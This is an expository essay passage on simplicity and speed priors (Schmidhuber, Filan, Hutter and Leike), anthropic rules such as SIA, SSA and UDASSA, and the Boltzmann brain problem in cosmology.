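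They can at least find out which of their conclusions depend on the language. In the toy world, a suitable record of 100 readings favored the toy physics over coin tossing by a factor of at least $2^{70}$. Writing the "exactly one" law in the language without XOR takes 24 bits instead of 8, which still leaves a factor of at least $2^{54}$. Anyone who uses any of the three languages above should therefore reject coin tossing after a record that fits this law. But no record bears on whether the far side of the ring obeys the law in its last 30 steps, and a change of language can reverse the answer to that question.

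## Weighing worlds by the computation they need

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they run. Two 100-bit programs get the same weight even if one prints its world in a second and the other takes longer than the age of our universe. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that the Solomonoff prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. The prior itself is also impossible to compute, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the right data later. Schmidhuber proposes weights that fall with both running time and length.

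### The FAST algorithm

Schmidhuber starts with an algorithm called FAST, a more efficient way of interleaving all programs. It works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program of length $l \le i$ bits for $2^{i-l}$ instructions. The next phase restarts these programs and runs each for twice as many instructions.

| Phase | Instructions for each 1-bit program | Each 2-bit program | Each 3-bit program | Each 4-bit program | Total |
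|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

Suppose a program of l bits needs t instructions to print x. It succeeds in the first phase i for which $2^{i-l}$ is at least t, so i must be at least $l + \log_2 t$. The smallest value of $l + \log_2 t$ among all programs for x is the Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x). Adding one bit to a program's length increases $l + \log_2 t$ by as much as doubling its running time.

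Schmidhuber postulates that all the histories FAST can't print within t steps should together get a probability inversely proportional to t. In the long run, each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives phase i the weight $2^{-i}$. The speed prior is then

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where the inner sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i.

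We can also get these weights from coin tosses. We toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, we set a time limit of $2^i$ instructions. We then run the reference machine until it exceeds the limit. Whenever it needs another bit of its program, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the time limit.

### Charging for length once or twice

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, S gives a program of length $l$ that runs for $t$ steps a weight of $2^{-2l}/t$. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also gets less weight within that phase. The paper proposes a variant, $S_{Kt}$, with weight $2^{-l}/t$. For example, a 10-bit program that runs for $2^{20}$ steps and a 20-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps both get $2^{-30}$ under $S_{Kt}$. Under S, the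 shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight as the longer one.

This difference matters most for worlds governed by chance. A program that copies coin tosses to its output has to read a new bit for every bit it prints, and each bit it reads halves the time limit. To copy 1,000 bits, it needs a starting limit above $2^{1{,}000}$, which has a probability below $2^{-1{,}000}$. Schmidhuber was troubled that his earlier priors gave a fixed chance of living in an endlessly complex world. S therefore removes that chance, but $S_{Kt}$ doesn't, because 1,000 steps add only about 10 bits to the copying program's penalty.

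For forecasting, it is better to keep such programs. Suppose each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Filan and colleagues prove that over n bits, a forecaster using $S_{Kt}$ loses at most

$$2D + 2\sqrt{LD}$$

more than that, where D grows no faster than log n. The bound requires that an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities up to a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of n steps. The term D grows because running times do. A program that takes $n^3$ steps to print n bits loses $3 \log_2 n$ bits of weight, which is about 60 bits after a million readings.

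| | Schmidhuber's S | Variant $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence with a polynomial-time program | At most of order log n | At most of order log n |
| Extra loss when the law involves chance | No useful bound known | At most of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
| Time to approximate the prior, for any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence with a polynomial-time program | Polynomial | Exponential |

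Filan and colleagues suspect that S has no comparable bound for laws of chance. They also prove that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, a polynomial-time program could carry out Putnam's construction, which always writes the less likely bit. The forecaster would then be wrong about every bit of a sequence on which it should make few errors, which is a contradiction.

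Penalizing time thus makes the prior computable, though it is still far too slow to use in general. Vladimir Vovk had found a faster method in 1989, but it requires choosing a time limit in advance and can't learn laws that exceed the limit, whereas a speed prior excludes no computable law.

### Predictions about physics

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) applies the Speed Prior S to the history of the whole universe. Assuming that a machine computes this history deterministically, he makes several unusual predictions.

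One prediction is that apparent randomness in physics comes from a short, fast pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks like coin tosses. If so, the decay times of distant neutrons should follow a common hidden pattern, and so should the results of measurements on entangled particles. This prediction depends on penalizing program length twice. The variant $S_{Kt}$ gives a world with true chance almost as much weight as the Solomonoff prior does, so it provides no comparable reason to look for a pattern in neutron decays.

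Schmidhuber says that finding the generator would verify the prediction, but that no fixed period of unsuccessful searching would refute it. A short program can print data that look random, such as the second billion binary digits of π. Missing data can also hide a pattern. Nobody would guess from 7, 19, 54, 57 that the full sequence was 1, 2, 3, ..., 100.

He also predicts that our universe won't get many times older than it is now. If all moments take about equally long to compute, the probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so the probability that it will last another 14 trillion years would be at most about one in a thousand. The prediction comes from the chance that the computer runs out of time, not from anything in the laws of the universe. A reasoner who assumes that there will always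 be another observation, and rescales the forecasts accordingly, doesn't get this result.

### The price of a quantum world

The toy world's history takes 65,536 cell updates. If a world's weight is inversely proportional to its running time, the penalty for this history is 16 bits. The penalty for a history of $10^{120}$ operations is $\log_2 10^{120}$, or about 399 bits, which is only 2.5 percent of the 16,000 bits that Hutter thinks the laws of physics might take. Simulating that longer history on a classical machine that squares every running time raises the penalty to 797 bits. For a classical universe, then, the time penalty is small compared with the length of the laws.

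Quantum mechanics changes this because the joint state of n entangled particles generally has at least $2^n$ amplitudes. A simulation that tracks all of them takes at least $2^n$ steps, which adds a penalty of about n bits. A gram of water contains about $10^{23}$ atoms, so the penalty for simulating it this way could be about $10^{23}$ bits. Some quantum systems can be simulated classically much faster, and nobody has proved that the rest can't be, but no fast general method is known.

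For a moderate number of particles, evidence can overcome the penalty. Suppose quantum theory predicts the result of an experiment on 100 particles with certainty, and the fastest classical program for the prediction takes $2^{100}$ steps. A rival theory gives that result a probability of one half. Each success halves the rival's probability relative to quantum theory, so about 100 successes offset the penalty for the running time. Repeating the experiment 100 times raises the penalty by only about 7 bits, because the running times add instead of multiplying.

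This doesn't work for the gram of water. A program can contain a record of m bits and print it in roughly m steps, so under $S_{Kt}$ any simulation that takes far more than $2^m$ steps gets less weight than that program. We would need about $10^{23}$ bits of data before the full simulation could get as much weight. Until then, $S_{Kt}$ would give more weight to a world that computes quantum effects only where our records require them and uses fast approximations everywhere else. This resembles the towel example, since the laws would depend on what observers measure.

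Schmidhuber predicts that large quantum computers won't work well, because they would need too many computational resources. A working one could refute his claim that a process described by the speed prior S generated our universe. It wouldn't refute the use of a speed prior for forecasting, since the forecaster could learn from the machine's successes. S gives a record x a probability of at most $2^{-Kt(x)}$, where $Kt(x)$ is the record's Levin complexity, so a record with a Levin complexity of 1,000 would be strong evidence for any rival prior that gives it a much higher probability. But it is difficult to prove that no short and fast classical program could have printed the same answers.

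### Worlds with parts left out

A time penalty can also favor worlds that omit whatever we can't see. Schmidhuber notes that our theory of gravity predicts apples fall in other galaxies. Nobody can check this, but we believe it because a separate law for those apples would make the theory more complicated. But a program that doesn't compute those apples takes less time to run.

Suppose it takes 40 extra bits to specify a region for the program to skip. $S_{Kt}$ then gives the shortened history more weight than the full one if the full one takes more than $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as long to compute. Under S, the extra 40 bits count twice, so the ratio would have to exceed $2^{80}$. If no signal from the region ever reaches us, no record can correct this weighting. Evidence for laws that would make the universe vast therefore needn't count against the prior, because the prior can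 give most weight to a history that follows those laws in the part we observe and omits the rest.

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007) discusses whether a penalty on computation should make us believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. In a classical universe, it probably shouldn't. Simulating 100 billion galaxies instead of one multiplies the running time by about 100 billion, which adds 37 bits to the penalty. A backdrop that reproduced every telescope image would take far more than 37 extra bits to describe.

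The same essay raises the question of whether I should think the universe is a coarse simulation of my own mind, since that would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. Here the numbers support the objection, because even if describing the connections in a human brain took $10^{15}$ bits, that would be a tiny fraction of the $10^{23}$ bits needed for the full simulation of a gram of water.

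### Whose computer pays

It isn't obvious why the amount of computation needed to simulate a world on a classical computer should affect whether the world exists. Schmidhuber answers that something may really be computing our universe. He imagines a "Great Programmer" with limited resources, who would choose the most efficient way of computing all universes and would be less likely to run longer computations. This explains the penalty on worlds that need more computation, but only for people who already believe in such a computer, because a universe that nothing computes has no running time.

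The answer also depends on assumptions about the computer. In a mailing-list exchange, a critic pointed out to Schmidhuber (2000) that some strings are much faster to compute on a quantum machine. The critic also described a computer that duplicates itself whenever it reads a new program bit, with one copy for each value of the bit. A speed prior based on that computer would no longer make true randomness improbable. Schmidhuber replied that duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, and that there is no evidence we need these to explain the world.

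His reply deals with the computer that duplicates itself, but not with the quantum machine. A classical computer can compute everything a quantum computer can, only more slowly, so quantum machines don't require uncountable sets. On a quantum reference machine, the penalty for n entangled particles could fall from about n bits to a multiple of log n. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because it limits differences in program length but not in running time. Here the difference in running time grows with n.

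We could instead justify the penalty by the reasoner's limits. Serious Science presents the speed prior as a reasonable way to translate limited resources into prior probabilities. A reasoner with limited time can't use a hypothesis that takes too long to run, so it makes sense to try the fast ones first. But a reasoner's inability to compute what a world does isn't evidence that the world doesn't exist.

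A reasoner's limits would also justify a different penalty, based on the time it takes to make a forecast instead of the time it takes to compute the world. In the toy world with the "exactly one neighbor" law, for example, every cell is dead after 32 steps and stays dead. Someone who knows this can forecast any later reading at once, without simulating the 64 cells. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. A limited reasoner can therefore believe in a world that takes a lot of computation and still make forecasts about it quickly.

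### The cost of producing observers

A short program can generate a world with an enormous number of inhabitants. If weights depend only on program length, the number of inhabitants can grow far faster than the weight falls as programs get longer. *Pascal's Mugging* therefore considers a penalty on computation. It calls the penalty "a hack that solves the problem", but doubts that explanations that need more computation are less likely.

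The penalty works because each observer takes at least one step to compute. A world with N observers therefore has a weight of at most $2^{-l}/N$ under $S_{Kt}$, and multiplying this by N gives no more than $2^{-l}$, however large N is. A world with $10^{100}$ observers is penalized by at least 332 bits, and a history that takes infinitely long to compute gets no weight. In the toy world, a second identical ring now adds one bit for running time to the bits needed to express "twice".

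The penalty also counts the steps spent on empty space and dead matter. If we favor worlds in proportion to their number of observers, a world's weight depends on its program length and its number of observers per step of computation. This may help quantum worlds, because in the many-worlds interpretation an exponentially long simulation could produce exponentially many branches with observers, so the two factors might roughly cancel. But a coarse simulation that computes minds and almost nothing else would produce even more observers per step.

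## Simple worlds with vast numbers of observers

The idea of favoring worlds in proportion to their number of observers predates speed priors. The philosopher Dennis Dieks used something like it in 1992, and Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, called it the self-indication assumption (SIA).

Suppose a world w has weight P(w) before we consider who lives in it. Let N be the number of observers it contains and n the number who have the same evidence as we do. SIA multiplies P(w) by n and then rescales all the weights so they add up to one. Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from a chosen class of observers in the actual world. If that class contains every observer, SSA multiplies P(w) by n/N.

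SSA and SIA give different predictions about how long humanity will last. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that we know we are among the first 200 billion. This is true of everyone on the first hypothesis, but of only one person in 1,000 on the second. SSA therefore raises the weight of the shorter future by a factor of 1,000 relative to the longer one. This reasoning is known as the Doomsday argument. Under SIA, n is 200 billion on both hypotheses, so their relative weight stays the same.

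Counting people is sometimes too coarse. *Observation Selection Theory*, which develops Bostrom's approach, describes a world whose only inhabitant is a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. He should presumably think he is twice as likely to be in the first room as in the second, but counting observers can't give this result because there is only one. Many theorists therefore count observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience. If these are all equally long, the man has twice as many in the first room, however short they are.

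### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in the year 2100. Physicists have only two candidate theories left, and considerations of symmetry favor neither. The universe contains $10^{24}$ observers on T1 and $10^{36}$ on T2. The physicists are planning a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely. Suppose they do the experiment anyway, and the result is a billion times more probable on T1. By the philosopher's reasoning, T2 would still be about 1,000 times more likely.

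Bostrom also considers a coin biased ten thousand to one toward tails. Heads creates a million people and tails creates one. Under SIA, someone who knows only that they exist because of the toss should be about 99 percent sure it landed heads. Bostrom thinks this is wrong because only people who exist can ask the question, so we are not a sample from all the people who might have existed. He accepts that our existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, but he sees no reason for it to favor many observers over a few.

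*The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* defends SIA with a coin toss that creates one person on heads and ten on tails. On tails, ten times as many people could turn out to be us, so tails should be ten times as likely. Suppose that K people might have existed, each with the same chance of being created. A toss that creates N of them creates any particular person with probability N/K, so learning that this person exists increases the hypothesis's weight in proportion to N. An outsider who asked whether the person exists, and was told that they do, would make the same calculation.

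The dispute is about whether we learn of our own existence in the same way, since we, unlike the outsider, couldn't have heard "no". Ordinary statistics doesn't settle this. Barlow (2025) points out in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that the classical model of a random experiment arguably assumes an observer who exists before the experiment starts, whereas here the toss determines who exists.

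Counting successes doesn't settle it either. After 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, about 500 people exist because of heads and 5,000 because of tails. If everyone guesses tails, ten people in eleven are right, but the guess is right for only half the tosses.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Bostrom writes that if he had to choose between SIA and the Doomsday argument, he would consider the Doomsday argument the lesser evil, but he thinks a better choice of reference class avoids both. The presumptuous philosopher thought experiment doesn't refute SIA on its own, because SSA also lets a philosopher draw strong conclusions about an empirical question, humanity's future, by counting people.

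### A sum that never converges

SIA has a separate problem with priors that favor simplicity. Suppose some program generates a world with one observer in our situation. We can add a loop that runs this world m times, and the result is a larger world with m such observers. The new program has to specify m, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. If $m = 2^{2^n}$, the program only has to contain the number n and the instruction to compute m from it. In a simple prefix code, n takes at most $2\log_2 n + 1$ bits. Let c be the number of bits in the rest of the program, which doesn't depend on n. The world's weight under SIA, before rescaling, is then at least

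$$2^{-(2\log_2 n + 1 + c)} \times 2^{2^n} = 2^{\,2^n - 2\log_2 n - 1 - c}$$

For n = 10, specifying n takes 7 bits and the world has $2^{1{,}024}$ observers in our situation, so its weight is $2^{1{,}017-c}$. For n = 20, the weight is $2^{1{,}048{,}567-c}$. The weights grow without limit as n increases, so their sum is infinite and no constant can rescale them to add up to one. Applying SIA to a prior based on program length therefore doesn't produce a probability distribution.

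Making the weights fall faster with program length doesn't fix this, at least for any computable penalty. The largest finite number that a k-bit program can print grows faster with k than any computable function, so some programs produce enough observers to outweigh the penalty. The speed priors do limit the sum, because they penalize running time.

Bostrom's formula for SIA avoids the problem by assuming that hypotheses with more than some finite number of observers have no weight. But if that limit is high, worlds close to it get nearly all the weight, so our beliefs about the size of the universe mostly depend on the limit we choose. Without a limit, a single world with infinitely many observers in our situation would make the sum infinite. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* questions whether the total number of experiences like ours is the right quantity to compare.

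### Making the address cost bits

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed an alternative on his mailing list in the late 1990s, but has since rejected it. It is called UDASSA, after the universal distribution and the "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, states the theory briefly, and *Summary of UDASSA* is a fuller version of the same text. The universal distribution weights objects by the programs that produce them, as the Solomonoff prior does for streams of data. Under UDASSA, we apply this distribution to observer-moments and reason as if our present moment were drawn at random with these weights.

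Finney suspects that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts. The first part, p, generates a universe, and the second part, s, selects an observer-moment in it. If we count only these programs, a moment x has the weight

$$W(x) = \sum_{(p,s)\,:\,s \text{ selects } x \text{ from the world of } p} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}\; 2^{-\text{length}(s)}$$

Hutter splits programs in the same way but looks for the single shortest pair that reproduces an observer's whole record. UDASSA adds up all the pairs that lead to one moment, so a moment gains weight if it occurs in several worlds or at several addresses in one world.

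It follows from Kraft's inequality that a world's inhabitants can't have more weight in total than the world itself. The machine has to know where s ends, so for a given world the possible selectors form a prefix code, and their weights add up to at most 1. Each selector picks out at most one moment. If we add up the weights of all the moments in the world of p, we therefore get

$$\sum_{s} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}\; 2^{-\text{length}(s)} = 2^{-\text{length}(p)} \sum_{s} 2^{-\text{length}(s)} \leq 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

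This holds even if the world contains infinitely many observers. The world programs form a prefix code too, so the total over all worlds is at most 1, and the prior exists. In the looped world, the $2^{2^n}$ observers in our situation now share a total of at most $2^{-(2\log_2 n + 1 + c)}$.

Nobody has proved that two-part programs contribute most of the weight. In a detailed assessment of UDASSA, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a program might save bits by describing the world and the observer together. For example, a selector could read the world's program as a set of coordinates, which would make the observer at that spot unusually easy to find.

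Supporters also disagree about what the weights mean. Finney assumes that only patterns of information exist and that the distribution measures them. Paul Christiano, who has defended UDASSA, starts from a distribution over experiences and doesn't assume that the world behind them is real. Carlsmith thinks neither view is necessary, because we can use the same weights while believing in an ordinary physical world.

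### A simple world against a crowded one

Suppose world B takes 10 more bits to describe than world A. World A contains one observer in our situation, and world B contains $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The table sets A's own weight to 1.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Favored world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's weight alone | 1 | $2^{-10}$ | A by $2^{10}$ |
| SIA | 1 | $2^{-10} \times 2^{40} = 2^{30}$ | B by $2^{30}$ |
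| UDASSA, address is a number on a list of observers in our situation | 1 | $2^{-10} \times 2^{40} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-10}$ | A by $2^{10}$ |
| UDASSA, address is one of $2^{40}$ places in either world | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-10} \times 2^{40} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-10}$ | B by $2^{30}$ |

In the third row, each observer in B needs a 40-bit address to distinguish it from the others, while A's only observer needs none. These addresses exactly cancel B's advantage from having more observers and restore A's lead, a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

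In the fourth row, both worlds have $2^{40}$ places, and an address gives a place's coordinates. World B has one of us in every place, while A has one of us in a single place and nobody elsewhere. The address of the observer in A now also takes 40 bits, so UDASSA gives B the same lead as SIA does.

Both kinds of selector exist, and UDASSA adds up their weights. A selector that uses the list must include instructions for recognizing observers in our situation. If these take s bits more to specify than instructions for reading off an observer at known coordinates, A's total is about $2^{-s}$ and B's is about $2^{-10}$. A has the larger total only if s is less than about 10, and it is hard to say whether recognizing observers could take so few extra bits. Kraft's inequality guarantees that a prior exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the simpler world gets more weight.

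A commenter on *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* compares two universes in which a coin toss determines whether someone makes a copy of us. The first contains a single human and a vast number of paperclips. A simple search finds the human, so if there are two copies, each is twice as hard to single out, and we should give copying a probability of one half. The second universe is full of interesting things, so the shortest way to find anyone is by coordinates. This makes a second copy as easy to find as the first, and the probability of copying is two thirds.

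Neither kind of address supports the presumptuous philosopher's argument. T2 describes a larger universe than T1, but nothing in the thought experiment implies that it is more densely populated. If the density of observers is the same, T2 has about a trillion (roughly $2^{40}$) times as many places, so specifying one takes about 40 more bits. Those bits cancel the advantage of having more observers. Under coordinate addresses, a world gains weight only if a larger share of its places contains someone in our situation.

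### Simply described places

Because addresses differ in length, some observers get more weight than others who have the same experience. Carlsmith imagines a million identical people in identical white rooms, who can't see the numbers on their doors. Suppose an address is the room number in binary, and each extra digit divides the weight by three. In binary, 10 is 1010, which is three digits longer than 1, so everyone should think they are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

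Such beliefs lead to strange bets. If only rooms 1 and 2 are occupied, room 1 gets three quarters of the weight. A bet that pays \$30 in room 1 and costs \$70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of \$5. But if both people accept it, together they lose \$40 every time. Carlsmith doesn't believe that a door's number could make him more likely to be behind it. He suggests that in physical worlds, the people with extra weight might be unusually tall or stand next to a large sign.

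However, unequal weights also allow UDASSA to deal with infinitely many observers, who cannot all have equal weight, just as infinitely many worlds cannot. If there are infinitely many numbered rooms, the first million hold about 99.97 percent of the weight. UDASSA therefore gives a world with a million rooms almost as much support as a world with infinitely many, whereas SIA would make us certain of the infinite one. Some supporters also hope that unequal weights give little weight to Boltzmann brains, observers that arise from random fluctuations with false memories of a past.

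Supporters can reply that real addresses wouldn't be door numbers, and that the true differences between people might be too small to matter except in enormous populations. Carlsmith answers that smaller differences would bring back the presumptuous philosopher problem, since extra observers would then add more to a world's total.

Since we don't know which addresses are short, we can in practice treat the people in the rooms as equally likely if they are in the same world, but this reply doesn't work for comparing worlds with different populations. Carlsmith describes a coin toss that creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails, in rooms with prime numbers, hats of various sizes and singing pigeons. The probability of heads is 1/10 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. Under UDASSA, it depends on whether the shortest addresses refer to the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something else, and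 nobody knows how to find out.

A third reply interprets the weights as a measure of how much we care about each person. On this view, nobody has to believe they are probably in room 1. But the view would justify giving the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100, just because 100 has more digits. Carlsmith compares this to caring less about people with the wrong hair color.

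He is open to the universal distribution as an ideal of reasoning and grants that it may handle infinite populations, and cases where the number of observers is unclear, better than SIA or SSA. But he thinks we are close to clueless about what it implies for observers, and warns supporters against choosing whichever addresses give the answers they already wanted.

### Thicker computers

Christiano uses UDASSA to decide how much a simulated mind counts. Suppose a mind runs on a computer two atoms thick, and someone splits the computer into two layers, each one atom thick, that both keep running the same program. If the split creates a second mind, we have to say exactly when this happens and whether it matters that the layers touched. In Christiano's version of UDASSA, a separate address points to each layer even before the split. The total weight therefore stays the same when the layers separate,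 but a mind on the thick computer counts twice as much as a mind on a thin one.

Dai questions this result. Suppose the mind's keeper offers it a choice between a move to a thinner computer and a coin toss that may shut it down. Each option halves the mind's expected weight, so the mind should be indifferent, but it could not tell from its experience that its computer had become thinner.

The result also depends on how a selector locates the computation. If it looks for computers instead of atoms, the thick machine counts once, regardless of its thickness. A selector could also find the machine at an early time and then follow the computation. It wouldn't need more bits if the machine lost a layer, but after a split it would need an extra bit to specify which half to follow. Finney's principle that even exact copies count doesn't determine whether two layers of atoms are two copies.

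### Which moment comes next

Dai's other objection is that UDASSA gives us no distribution over our future experiences. It assigns weights to individual observer-moments without linking them into lives. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, so that there are three people the day after. The probability that you are the original is 1/2 if each split divides your expectations evenly, but it seems to be 1/3 if the three moments have equal weight. UDASSA provides the weights of the three moments, but no rule for which of them continue your present moment.

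A strict supporter can say there is no fact about which one you will be, and that we should make choices using the weights alone. Christiano accepts something like this when he gives up trying to be selfish, because he doesn't understand what makes a later experience his own.

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* presents the problem as a game played for chocolate bars. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the experimenter copies you and later kills one of the two copies, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. You don't learn which of the three possible people you are, but you may accept or refuse three deals, two before the killing and one after it.

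| | Not copied | Copy that survives | Copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second deal | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third deal | −2 | +2.1 | – |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Before the killing, specifying each copy takes one more bit than specifying an uncopied person, so you give probability 1/2 to not being copied and 1/4 to being each copy. The first two deals then look profitable. After the killing, the survivor is the only match in the copied world, so specifying them no longer takes the extra bit. You now consider both worlds equally likely and accept the third deal. Nobody ends up with more chocolate, and both copies lose some.

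A commenter objects that you should update on having survived instead of calculating a new address. Updating removes the 1/4 probability for the copy that died and leaves two-to-one odds that you weren't copied, so you refuse the third deal. The objection works for the Solomonoff prior, which assigns weight to whole streams of observations. UDASSA assigns weight to the later moment on its own, so it has no earlier probabilities to update. A supporter could require addresses that follow one person through time, because the copy's death wouldn't shorten those. But that would add the links between moments that the theory was meant to avoid.

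### The choice of reference class

SSA also keeps the sum finite for worlds with finite populations. The fraction n/N never exceeds 1, so a world can't gain weight by adding observers. But SSA requires us to choose the class we imagine being drawn from, and the choice changes the result.

*Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with a fair coin. Heads creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, while tails creates only the person with the black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. You see that your beard is black. If the reference class contains all observer-moments, yours is one of four on heads and one of two on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. If the class contains only the moments of people who know they have black beards, every moment in it matches your evidence whichever way the coin lands, so the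 probability stays at 1/2.

The second choice avoids the Doomsday argument, but if we put only people with exactly our evidence in the class every time, n/N is 1 in every world that contains at least one such person, and our evidence can't favor any of these worlds over the others. The same thing happened in Srednicki and Hartle's model universe when we counted only the observers who see red. *Observation Selection Theory* therefore rules out the smallest class but doesn't single out another, and it allows rational people to choose different classes.

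UDASSA needs a reference machine and a set of selectors instead of a reference class, and these affect the results at least as much as a reference class would. With SSA, we can at least see which class someone has chosen and calculate what follows from it.

### Worlds that differ only in what we can't see

The rules differ most clearly when we change a world without affecting anything we could observe. Suppose a world contains one observer in our situation and one with different evidence. The table shows how three changes affect the world's weight, ignoring the bits needed to describe the change itself.

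| Change | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, only those with our evidence | UDASSA, list of observers in our situation | UDASSA, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a copy of us in an empty place | Doubles | Rises by a third | Same | Same | Doubles |
| Add a second copy of the whole world | Doubles | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Put a million people unlike us in empty places | Same | Falls by a factor of 500,001 | Same | Same | Same |

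In the first row, under SSA with all observers, our share of the population rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the second row, there are twice as many of us, but specifying coordinates takes one more bit because there are twice as many places.

As with the choice of language, if we choose the wrong rule here, no observation can correct the mistake. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to avoid counting copies, since it depends only on whether a computation runs and not on how many times it runs.

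## Boltzmann brains and proportions in infinite worlds

Two observers can have the same memories even if only one lived through the remembered events. If a world lasts long enough, random motion may occasionally assemble a Boltzmann brain, an observer that seems to remember a childhood and a night sky. Some cosmological theories seem to predict far more Boltzmann brains than observers who evolved, so whether we should trust our memories depends on the weights we give to places in a world. Some supporters of UDASSA hope it will give Boltzmann brains little weight.

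### How often a brain assembles itself

The idea goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, who worked out the statistical theory of heat in the nineteenth century. The entropy of a system is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Most arrangements have high entropy, so a system left alone almost always drifts toward equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, but it can still fluctuate to lower entropy. *You are not a Boltzmann Brain* (Norton, 2022) gives the example of a gas with $10^{24}$ molecules, which are all in the left half of their container with probability $2^{-10^{24}}$. In general, the probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is proportional to $e^{-\Delta S}$.

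Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium and that we live in the aftermath of a huge fluctuation. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, credits Arthur Eddington with finding the flaw in 1931. Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones, so an observer in such a universe should expect no more order than an observer needs in order to exist, not billions of galaxies. Carroll writes that *Can the universe afford inflation?* (Albrecht and Sorbo, 2004) extended this argument to the extreme case, in which the most common observer would be a lone brain surrounded by equilibrium.

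Carroll estimates how often this would happen in the far future of our universe, which he models as a gas of photons and gravitons at a temperature T equivalent to $10^{-33}$ electronvolts. Each particle carries about that much energy, so assembling a brain of mass M removes about M/T particles from the gas and lowers its entropy by about the same number. A brain with $6 \times 10^{23}$ protons and neutrons gives a ΔS of about $10^{66}$ and a rate of about $e^{-10^{66}}$. This rate is so small that it hardly matters whether it is per second or per billion years. Carroll then compares two universes, each with the same volume as the region we can observe.

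| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | $10^{18}$ seconds | $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds |
| Evolved observers | $10^{11}$ to $10^{124}$ | $10^{11}$ to $10^{124}$ |
| Expected Boltzmann brains | Practically 0 | About $e^{10^{122}}$ |

Evolution makes brains far more efficiently than random fluctuations do, but it requires a biosphere far from equilibrium. If the universe starts in equilibrium, a fluctuation that produces a biosphere is enormously less likely than one that produces a single brain.

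### Why a cosmological constant raises the problem

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about Boltzmann brains, because they expected the universe either to collapse long before one could form or to expand until no matter was left to make one. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space. If that is right, our universe will approach de Sitter space, in which each observer is surrounded by a horizon, and no signal from beyond it can ever arrive. According to quantum theory, this horizon has a very low but permanent temperature, so the region inside it resembles a box of gas that never cools completely.

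Dyson, Kleban and Susskind (2002), in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treat this region as a closed quantum system with an entropy of about $10^{120}$. Such a system eventually returns close to any state it has been in, so our universe would start again about once every $e^{10^{120}}$ years. But it would rarely start with inflation, the brief, extremely rapid expansion that most cosmologists think began its history. About $e^{10^{100}}$ microscopic states look like our present world, and only about $e^{10^{10}}$ of them could have developed from an inflationary beginning. The rest came to look this way through a series of very unlikely events. Livable worlds unlike ours are even more common, such as one with our chemical elements but background radiation at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. Dyson and colleagues suggest that perhaps we don't live in a world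 with a true cosmological constant.

Theorists disagree about which fluctuations are common. Albrecht and Sorbo calculate how often our universe would emerge from a larger fluctuating one and find that histories with inflation are exponentially more likely than those without it.

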